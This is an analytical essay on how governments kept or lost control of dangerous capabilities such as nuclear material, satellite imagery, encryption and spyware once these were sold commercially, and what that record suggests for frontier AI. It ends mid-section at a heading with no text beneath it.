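# Controlling dangerous capabilities after they pass from state laboratories to commercial markets

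## How capabilities leave state monopoly

A capability is under state monopoly when only governments, or contractors working for them, can supply it. Several dangerous technologies of the twentieth century began that way, or close to it. Only governments enriched uranium and photographed foreign territory in detail from orbit, and they were the main users of strong encryption and the fastest computers. Companies now sell all of these, along with tools for breaking into phones. Under commercial supply, companies choose their buyers, so a government that wants to keep a capability from some people has to work through licences, export rules, customer checks and the sellers' own rules. Some of these controls worked for decades and others collapsed. This record matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to try similar controls on the most capable models.

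### Four ways a monopoly ends

A legislature can deliberately open a state monopoly to private companies. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up what Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls a "virtual government monopoly", under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *Nuclear Power*, a Michigan Law Review article on liability, reports that the government was to own all special nuclear material (enriched uranium and plutonium), including any that did not yet exist. In 1954 Congress passed a new Act that let the Commission license private companies. Industry had complained that secrecy kept it from the technical data, but Walker puts more weight on prestige, as officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. By August 1955 five power companies had announced plans for plants. The government gave up control in stages.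 The Commission lent out the fuel but kept title to it, and Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964. Enriching uranium remained a government business in the United States until 1998, when the government sold its enrichment company to private investors.

Congress opened high-resolution satellite imaging to private companies in much the same way, with the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. A statute lets a government attach conditions before any company has something to sell. In the nuclear case, the statute also gave the regulator a stake in the industry's growth, because the Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Walker judges that this dual role gradually damaged the Commission's credibility.

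Governments lost their monopoly on cryptography because outsiders developed it independently. In the 1970s academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found the idea a few years earlier, but keeping it secret did not stop others from finding it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to get the foundation to stop funding such research, failed, and then turned to arms-export rules. Firms had sold cipher machines, including the early Enigma, since the 1920s, so *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, slightly overstates the case when it describes encryption before the 1970s as purely a government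 matter with no real commercial use. But in the 1970s strong encryption became a matter of published mathematics, just as banks and computer firms began to need it. Nobody decides to end this kind of monopoly, so no licensing system is in place when it ends.

Private firms such as Control Data and Cray Research built supercomputers, so the state never strictly had a monopoly on them. But a machine cost millions of dollars, and weapons laboratories and code-breaking agencies were among the few buyers with both the money and the problems to justify one. Then prices fell, and by the late 1990s ordinary processors were reaching speeds that US export rules had treated as supercomputing a few years before. When a capability spreads this way, no invention or statute marks the end of the government's hold on it, so the government has to set a performance threshold and keep raising it.

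Spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone or computer, spread partly through people who had learned the trade in intelligence services. Nir Lempert spent 22 years in Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of the NSA, before running the Mer Group, which sells surveillance products. Such ties are common in the Israeli industry, according to The Intercept's *How Israel Became a Hub for Surveillance Technology* (2016). Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, trace the Emirati firm DarkMatter to Project Raven, for which the United Arab Emirates recruited former US intelligence operatives.

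Government demand has helped move these capabilities into the market at least as much as the departure of state-trained staff has. Two of the best-known spyware firms grew out of private businesses that governments approached. Hacking Team started in Milan in 2003 as a cyberdefence company and moved into offensive tools after the city's police asked for help recording a suspect's Skype calls, according to O'Reilly's *In the Right Hands*. The founders of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, knew little about intelligence work when agencies approached them. They brought in a former operative of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and set up the company in 2010, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* notes that many governments buy such tools because they have little capacity in-house. British intelligence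 now puts the number of states with commercial hacking tools at about 100, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*.

Commercial vendors do a large share of the most advanced work. Google's threat analysts found 25 zero-days (software flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) in active use in 2023, and their report *Buying Spying* (2024) attributes 20 of them to commercial vendors. Google traced 42 of the zero-days exploited in 2025, 18 of them to vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). These counts omit attacks that nobody caught or traced, and the most careful state agencies may well account for many of those.

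### The six cases

Few of these monopolies ended on a single day, and for two of the six capabilities there was no strict monopoly to end.

| Capability | Last state-only date | First commercial supply | Danger | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1954 (US) | Private plant plans in 1955; first privately financed US plant running in 1960 | Diversion of material to weapons; accidents | Operator licences and accounting for material |
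| Imaging satellites | 1992 (US, sharp images) | 1999, with one-metre images from the Ikonos satellite | Enemies can watch troops and bases | Operator licences |
| Strong encryption | Early 1970s, roughly | Later 1970s | Spies and criminals can hide their messages | Export licences |
| Supercomputers | No clear date; governments were the leading early buyers | 1960s in small numbers; 1990s for ordinary processors of similar speed | Weapons design and code-breaking | Export licences above a performance threshold |
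| Synthetic DNA | None | 1980s for short strands; about 2000 for whole genes | Building a dangerous virus from its published sequence | Customer screening |
| Spyware | Early 2000s, roughly | After 2003 (Hacking Team), then 2010 (NSO Group) | Governments spying on journalists and opponents | Export licences and vetting of government buyers |

Synthetic DNA only partly fits the pattern of a capability leaving state monopoly. Making pathogens was never a strict state monopoly, because microbes grow in nature and hospitals, universities and vaccine makers have always cultured them. Governments did operate on a larger scale. The Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The case is relevant here because companies now sell a service that could make a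 weapon quicker to develop, and they do most of the checking themselves.

Frontier AI developed in the opposite order. Companies built frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, first, and they built them for a commercial market. Governments had funded some of the earlier research, but they dealt with the finished models as customers and evaluators. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a market in which a few firms in the United States and China make the leading models and almost every other state relies on access to them. Most users have hosted access, which means they use a model over the internet while its weights (its learned numerical parameters) stay on the provider's computers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on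 its own schedule in July 2026, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later. A government that wants to control frontier AI therefore has no monopoly that it can open on its own terms, and has to fit its conditions to products that already have users.

### When a control counts as surviving

A control survives if, once a market exists, it is still in force, covers most of the supply and changes who gets the capability. American export limits on strong encryption stayed in force for some two decades after companies began selling the technology, but they covered too little of the supply. Foreign firms outside the limits took market share from American ones, and free software carried strong encryption abroad. Vermeer concludes that the limits very likely slowed its spread around the world, while motivated users,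 who may have worried the agencies most, could still get it. The limits therefore mostly affected the wrong buyers. Even a control that meets all three conditions could do more harm than good.

Whether a control works depends a good deal on the structure of the market. A chokepoint is a scarce input, facility or service that every supplier or user must depend on, such as the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a nuclear weapon. Foreign availability is the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent from suppliers outside the controlling country's reach. The lag is the time between a capability's appearance under control and its appearance in uncontrolled supply. Falling costs can limit the lag even when nothing leaks. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that in 2026 a developer could replicate, for single-digit millions of dollars, an AI model that cost tens of millions to train in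 2023.

Governments control these capabilities mostly by requiring permission. An operator licence lets a company run a facility or system under set conditions, and an export licence lets it send an item, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". The US Commerce Department can send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a named export. In June 2026 the department sent one to the AI developer Anthropic, covering any foreign person's access to the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

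Sellers' own tools include customer screening and industry consortia. In customer screening, the seller checks who is buying, what they ordered and why they want it. An industry consortium is a group of competing companies that sets common rules for its members and checks that they follow them.

### Earlier comparisons

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI. The comparison uses four criteria: whether the technology poses security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether the field is hard to enter, and whether the technology depends on physical assets that can be controlled. Nuclear technology meets all four. Encryption meets the first two, but the field is easy to enter and there are no physical assets to control. Vermeer found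 that effective regimes focus on physical assets, and warned policymakers against relying heavily on controls over software or model weights. If AI stays expensive and tied to hardware that inspectors can monitor, Vermeer thinks parts of the nuclear model could apply. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, genetic engineering would be the better guide, since researchers in that field agreed on shared norms and temporarily paused their own experiments.

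These are one analyst's yes-or-no ratings of four broad fields, so they can help identify what to investigate but support few firm conclusions. The genetics case also excludes synthetic biology by design, and therefore the market in made-to-order DNA.

Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US–Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states coordinate export controls. They examined each one's purpose and powers, how its members govern it, and what happened when a state broke the rules. Their main lesson is that verification matters. Chemical weapons inspectors can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of notice and the state cannot refuse, whereas the biological convention has no inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for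 Compute Governance* (2025) similarly presents the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

Treaties of this kind mainly bind governments, while the harder problem in a commercial market is controlling whom companies sell to. The Wassenaar Arrangement comes closest to addressing that problem, but it is a weak example. It has been in force since 1996, so it clearly meets that condition, but it is much harder to show that it changes who obtains the listed items. It has no inspectors, each member applies the shared lists in its own way, and Russia has used the consensus requirement to block updates.

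Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. One difference Hatz lists is that private industry leads in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Hatz answers that much of this literature does not need the two to be alike, because writers use nuclear history as a source of vocabulary for strategic rivalry, failures to avoid, and precedents that make bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it gives much less support to a prediction that a particular control will last, because such a prediction depends on the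 cases being alike in the ways that matter.

Most of the evidence in such comparisons is American. Vermeer's account of encryption is largely about US rules, and Hatz searched only for works in English. Spyware is the main exception among the six cases, since it involves Israeli, Italian and Emirati firms. Relying on American evidence can distort both the dates and the lessons. The French company Spot Image was selling satellite pictures from 1986, six years before the American statute, though they were coarser than the later American ones. A history told from the perspective of the country that led the market will probably make national controls look stronger than one told from the perspective of a country with a small share.

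Prevented misuse is rarely visible. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. Controls surely account for some of that gap, but nobody can rerun the period without them to find out how much. Successful cheating is also hard to detect. Biopreparat ran from 1973 until 1991, in breach of the biological weapons convention for most of that time, and Western intelligence agencies learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

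## Nuclear power: licensing plants and accounting for material

When the United States let private companies into nuclear power, the government kept control mainly by licensing each plant and making companies account for their enriched uranium and plutonium by weight. Both controls still apply to every commercial reactor in the country. Governments were much less successful at protecting designs. In the 1970s a Pakistani metallurgist copied the plans for European centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

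### How the monopoly opened

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of information as well as material. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone with no government ties, so lawyers call it "born secret". The 1954 Act kept the category but let the Atomic Energy Commission share the parts that reactor companies needed.

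When Congress ended the requirement that the government own reactor fuel, President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". After mid-1973 companies had to own their fuel. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) preserved the Commission's power to regulate the material and set conditions on its export. The government lost little control by giving up title, as long as it could still find out where the material was.

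In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and licensing, and another agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power. Critics had long objected to having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. But according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the split became urgent during the energy crisis of 1973–74 because President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. Congressional staff had considered a split in 1956 and advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people.

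Enrichment went private last. Congress created a government-owned company, USEC, in 1992 to run the two enrichment plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) dates its oversight of them to March 1997. The regulator was therefore in place sixteen months before investors bought the company in July 1998. *Uranium Enrichment*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the government's proceeds from the sale at about $1.9 billion. The industry fared worse than the regulator after the sale. Wald, writing in the *Breakthrough Journal*, blames the private company for botching the switch to newer technology. The company closed its last plant in 2013, and for years afterwards the country's only commercial source of enriched uranium was a New Mexico plant owned by the European consortium Urenco.

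### Getting and keeping a licence

The applicant, usually an electric utility or a group of them, files a safety analysis under the two-step procedure of the 1954 Act. The analysis describes the site, design, safety features and plan of operation. The regulator's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, review it separately. After a public hearing, the commissioners or a licensing board decide whether to grant a construction permit. Once the company has built the plant, the regulator checks it again and, if satisfied, grants the operating licence that lets the company load fuel. Since 1989 applicants have also been able to seek one combined licence for both stages. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the company can apply to renew it.

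The two steps let companies start building before all the safety questions were settled. In the 1950s no standard reactor existed, so the Commission judged each application separately and required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no undue risk to the public. It could add requirements later. In 1971, after tests cast doubt on emergency cooling systems, the Commission in effect limited how much heat reactors could generate, so some plants might have to run at lower power. The hearings on a permanent rule took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

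The NRC has also kept full-time resident inspectors at plants since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). A year later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC responded by posting at least two inspectors at each site and setting up an office to study operating data, while the industry created its own inspection body. The NRC can fine a company for each day it breaks the rules, or suspend or revoke its licence, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

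Nuclear licensing has lasted partly because reactors are easy to license. A reactor takes years to build, cannot be moved and stops without fuel, so a regulator who refuses permission can usually enforce the refusal.

### The Price–Anderson liability cap

The Commission sometimes issued permits before it had good answers to safety questions. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The commissioners approved the application three to one and added the word "conditional" to the permit. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation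 escaped.

Senator Clinton Anderson wanted Congress to make the committee's reports public and require a hearing on every reactor. The Commission opposed both ideas, but it badly wanted a law on accident insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but companies feared that a serious accident would cost far more. General Electric told Congress that without a law it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. Anderson attached his reforms to the insurance bill, and the Commission accepted them to avoid losing the bill.

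Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the government added $500 million of cover to the $60 million available from private insurers, and the law capped the industry's liability for an accident at the total. If damages exceeded that, victims would have to depend on Congress for more money. Walker and Wellock report that Anderson chose the $500 million "rather arbitrarily", to avoid promising the industry unlimited public money. Reactor owners have since replaced the government's share with a jointly funded pool of roughly $16 billion, and Congress has extended the system to 2065.

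Private companies would not enter the nuclear industry without a cap on their liability. The cap moved part of the risk of a disaster from the companies to the public, and in return the public got to see the safety reviews. Companies built frontier AI models without waiting for a liability cap, so governments had no comparable concession to offer in exchange for scrutiny.

### Exporting equipment and know-how

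The NRC separately licenses exports of reactors, their main components, enrichment equipment and nuclear material under federal regulations (10 CFR Part 110). Before a company can ship a reactor or its fuel, the buyer's country generally needs a cooperation agreement with the United States. The buyer must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), promise not to make explosives, and ask for American consent before passing the goods on.

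The Department of Energy controls exports of nuclear know-how under 10 CFR Part 810. The rule covers engineers who advise foreign reactor projects, and also deemed exports, such as showing controlled designs to a foreign employee. Many kinds of help to approved countries need no individual application, but help with enrichment needs specific approval for any country. Part 810 is much harder to enforce than controls on equipment, because a reactor vessel has to pass through a port, while know-how can be shared in a conversation that leaves no customs record.

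### Accounting for material

Plants that process uranium or plutonium must periodically stop, measure everything they hold and compare the result with their records. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and then finds 515 kg in its stores. It should have 520 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or have gone out with the waste, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

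The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. Measurement error alone can produce a shortfall of 5 kg, which is uncomfortably close to that amount. If the overall error is 1 percent of the 1,000 kg that came in, the standard error is 10 kg, and a plant with no plutonium missing would show a shortfall of 5 kg or more about three years in ten.

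Inspectors therefore set the alarm level high enough that a plant that has lost no material rarely triggers it. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss, the loss has to be at least about 3.3 times the standard error. The smallest loss they can detect this reliably grows with the size of the plant.

| Plutonium handled between stocktakes | Standard error at 1 percent | Loss that inspectors would catch 95 percent of the time | In significant quantities |
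|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 kg | 3.3 kg | 0.4 |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg | 4 |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |

The last row is roughly the amount of plutonium that Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant would separate in a year at full capacity. With one stocktake a year, inspectors relying on material accounting alone could miss enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. More frequent stocktakes help because less material passes through between them, but even a monthly balance with 1 percent error would detect only losses above about 22 kg. The IAEA also uses cameras, seals and resident inspectors to help detect losses that accounting would miss.

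In 2003 Japan disclosed that an older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium over a quarter of a century, around 3 percent of all the plutonium it had handled. Officials later cut the figure to about 59 kg by accounting for plutonium in waste and improving their estimates.

### The missing uranium at NUMEC

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, processed highly enriched uranium for the government. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission checked the company's stocks and found an unexplained loss of more than 90 kg. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use, so the missing material was potentially enough for several weapons.

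Nobody has established where the missing uranium went. Some CIA officials came to believe that Israel had obtained it. The company's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged anyone. Some of the uranium ended up in floors, filters and waste, but people who have studied the case still disagree about how much of the loss that explains.

Until then the Commission had relied heavily on financial incentives to keep material safe. The uranium was valuable and companies had to pay for what they lost, so officials assumed that companies would guard it. NUMEC paid about $1.1 million, which settled its account with the government but did not establish whether a foreign state had the uranium. After an outside panel reviewed the system, the Commission set up new safeguards offices in 1967 and tightened its rules on measuring and recording material. Rules on guards,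 barriers and transport came later, and Walker and Wellock link the toughest of them to the fear of terrorism in the early 1970s.

Material accounting failed at NUMEC, but the case also supports using it. The accounts were too poor to show what had happened, yet without them the government might never have known that anything was missing.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo, helping to translate documents on an advanced centrifuge. He went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of the companies that made the parts, which were just as useful. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because he had never properly received the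 summons.

Khan's buyers then went to many of the same European suppliers. Export controls at the time listed complete centrifuges more clearly than the valves, special steel and electrical inverters that go into them, and many firms sold these items openly. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

By then Khan was selling too, and from the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge designs or parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Its Dubai-based manager had components made to order at a factory in Malaysia, which had not agreed to control them. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying thousands of these parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. Supplier countries had already extended their export control lists to dual-use parts in 1992, after discovering Iraq's weapons programme. In 2004 the UN Security Council required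 every state to adopt export controls.

No stocktake could have caught the original theft, because Urenco still had its designs after Khan copied them. But the network also needed physical parts, and the seizure of a shipment of parts finally exposed it, nearly three decades after the theft.

### What could be counted in AI

AI chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, because they can be counted individually. If a data centre has 10,000 registered chips, receives 2,000 and ships 500, it should have 11,500. If inspectors find 11,480, then 20 chips are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. A count could also start in only a few places. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI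 chips have one to three.

The opening stock of chips is a problem because companies sold huge numbers before anyone kept a register. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would most need, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, then about 4 more years to deploy them widely enough. Existing chips have counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software can access them.

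Large data centres are hard to hide, and small ones may be easier to find than one would expect. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let anyone own that many without registering them. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Electricity can also be accounted for in the same way as plutonium, because the power leaving a substation must equal what customers' meters record, plus losses. A Canadian utility used this method to find cannabis growers who were stealing power at sites of roughly the same size, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

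A cluster hidden behind the meter of a large factory is harder to find. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, searching for such clusters would take about as many inspections as American workplace safety officials carry out, some 30,000 a year. That looks feasible for a rich country with good records, but the estimate excludes sites that generate their own power.

This kind of accounting does not work for model weights, because they can be copied. The formula works for plutonium because material that leaves one place is no longer there. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's balance still comes to zero. A company can log who opens the file and limit how fast data leaves the building, which may reveal a theft in progress. Once the weights have left the building or the developer has published them, nobody can establish how many copies exist.

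Research gives inspectors even less to count. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had made about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open-weight models, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing power, so inspectors would be more likely to notice it. Scher also suggests posting full-time auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the NRC's resident inspectors. They could monitor known companies but would be of little use against a secret project.

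### Classifying AI research

Some researchers would follow the 1946 Act and make dangerous AI research secret. The *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Restricted Data as a precedent for giving officials power to control or prohibit certain AI research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how this could work under American law. Congress would authorise an agency to classify sensitive findings, including those from companies and universities, and anyone who published them would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets.

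Nuclear history offers some support for keeping research secret. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But such secrets may not last long. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who documented how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project and expects that key AI ideas would leak even under equally tight security.

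The constitutional objection is that a ban on publishing is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that comes from that case, a ban is allowed only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

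AI research would probably be harder to suppress than bomb designs. By 1979 everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher thought in 2025 that a court might find the dangers of AI too speculative. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not weights, which only instruct a machine.

The Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. If the model is hosted, perhaps only its answers would be secret, since the provider can filter them, but if it is open-weight, the weights might be secret too. They also doubt that secrecy is the right tool if ordinary people can soon get such answers from a model, and suggest that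 governments look at the later steps toward causing harm. For nuclear weapons, that would mean guarding the plutonium and uranium that a bomb maker still has to obtain.

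## Imaging satellites: licensing operators and restricting pictures in wartime

American companies need a government licence to photograph the Earth from orbit, and under that licence officials can order them to stop photographing a place or selling pictures of it. There is no public record of officials ever giving such an order. In 2001, the US government bought all the pictures of Afghanistan to keep them off the market. During the war with Iran in 2026, it asked companies to withhold their pictures. One of the largest agreed within weeks of the first strikes, but Iran could still get pictures from elsewhere.

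### How sharp pictures reached the market

American spy satellites began returning film in 1960, and by the mid-1960s the best could pick out objects about a metre across. The public had Landsat, a civilian government programme. Its pictures in the 1980s had a resolution of 30 metres, meaning each pixel covered a square of ground 30 metres wide, so a large building might fill a few pixels.

Congress first tried to commercialize satellite imaging with the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984. The Act transferred the sale of Landsat pictures to a private company and let the Commerce Department license private satellites. But it required operators to offer their raw data to every buyer on the same terms, which ruled out exclusive deals, and no company built a satellite under the Act.

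Foreign competition then changed the debate. France was selling pictures at 10-metre resolution from 1986, a Soviet trade agency offered 5-metre resolution a year later, and by 1992 Russia was advertising 2-metre resolution. That year's Land Remote Sensing Policy Act repealed the 1984 law and let private operators choose their customers and prices. When the aerospace company Lockheed applied to sell pictures at 1-metre resolution, officials had to decide how close to spy-satellite quality commercial pictures could come. In March 1994, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 23, in which he instructed officials to look favourably on systems that matched what foreign sellers already offered or planned to offer. In return, operators had to accept interruptions to their operations in a crisis.

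Lockheed got its licence that spring. Its joint venture, Space Imaging, lost its first satellite at launch, then put Ikonos into orbit in September 1999. Ikonos was the first commercial satellite to match the sharpness of spy satellites first launched more than thirty years earlier.

### What the licence requires

States have to license imaging companies in some form because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires them to authorise and supervise what private actors do in space, as the Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* explains. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, does this under 15 CFR Part 960.

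The company files an application that describes its owners, satellites, orbits, sensors and ground stations, and how it will protect its commands and data from intruders. NOAA sends the application to the Defense, State and Interior Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary of Defense determines which conditions national security requires, and the Secretary of State does the same for foreign policy. The statute gives the Commerce Department 120 days to decide. A licensed company must keep records, report changes to its system and admit inspectors. The statute set the fine for violations at up to $10,000 a day, which is small for a satellite company, but the government can also ask a court to suspend or end the licence.

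For years the conditions also limited what companies could sell. Operators of the first half-metre satellites had to wait 24 hours before releasing their sharpest pictures. Until 2014 American companies could not sell pictures sharper than half a metre to ordinary customers. NOAA then moved the limit to a quarter of a metre.

The emergency power usually called shutter control lets the Commerce Department order an operator to stop collecting or distributing pictures of a given area for a limited time, if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State asks for it. The regulations now call this a limited-operations directive. It should be easy to enforce, because the operator keeps the satellite and sells only its output. A company that sells hosted access to an AI model likewise keeps the model and can cut off a customer at once, though neither company can take back what it has already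 delivered.

In 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote the regulations to depend on what pictures are available from foreign sources. NOAA now puts each satellite system into one of three tiers, depending on who else sells equivalent pictures.

| Tier | Who else sells equivalent pictures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign companies, or others without a US licence | The basic ones in the statute |
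| 2 | Only other US licence holders | The company must also obey limited-operations directives |
| 3 | Nobody | As in tier 2, plus special restrictions for one year, renewable up to three |

The time limit in tier 3 mattered most. Previously, an agency could impose a restriction that stayed in place until someone argued successfully for its removal. Under the new rule, restrictions expire, and in the summer of 2023, as the first of them reached three years, NOAA lifted 39 restrictions. These included worldwide limits on the sharpest radar pictures, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. Some limits remained over less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface.

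The government gave up shutter control over tier 1 systems because a wartime blackout is pointless if customers can buy the same pictures abroad. As foreign satellites improve, more American systems belong in tier 1, so shutter control covers less of the industry each year even if nobody repeals it.

A 2007 German law requires companies to check each order for high-resolution pictures, looking at who is buying, the area shown, the level of detail and how quickly the buyer wants delivery. If the combination looks sensitive, the company needs government permission for that sale. This is closer to customer screening than to shutter control. It could block a sale to a hostile army while letting a newspaper buy the same picture, which a ban covering a whole area can't do.

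### The limit on pictures of Israel

One American restriction depended on what was available abroad long before 2020. In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, under which the government may license satellite pictures of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA set the resolution limit at 2 metres. Kruczek, in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, calls the amendment the only restriction in US law on pictures of a specific country.

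The limit greatly reduced the detail a buyer could see. A tank about 8 metres long and 4 metres wide covers 200 pixels at a resolution of 0.4 metres, but only eight at 2 metres. While American companies were nearly the only sellers of high-resolution pictures, the rule probably kept sharp views of Israel off the open market.

By its terms, the rule should have loosened automatically once foreign companies caught up. Kruczek reports that by 2012 the European firm Airbus and a South Korean seller were both offering pictures of Israel sharper than 2 metres. NOAA kept its 2-metre limit until 2020, when it moved to 0.4 metres after researchers at Oxford had documented the foreign sales. By then it acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries were selling better pictures than American firms could. Because buyers could order sharper pictures from Airbus during those eight years, the rule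 mostly hindered American sellers, and archaeologists and human rights researchers who relied on cheap or free American pictures.

A restriction tied to foreign availability needs someone who is required to check the foreign market by a deadline. The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment did not assign anyone that duty or set a deadline. The 2020 rule handles this better because a company can ask NOAA to move its system to a lower tier, and companies have a strong incentive to watch their rivals.

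### Buying the pictures

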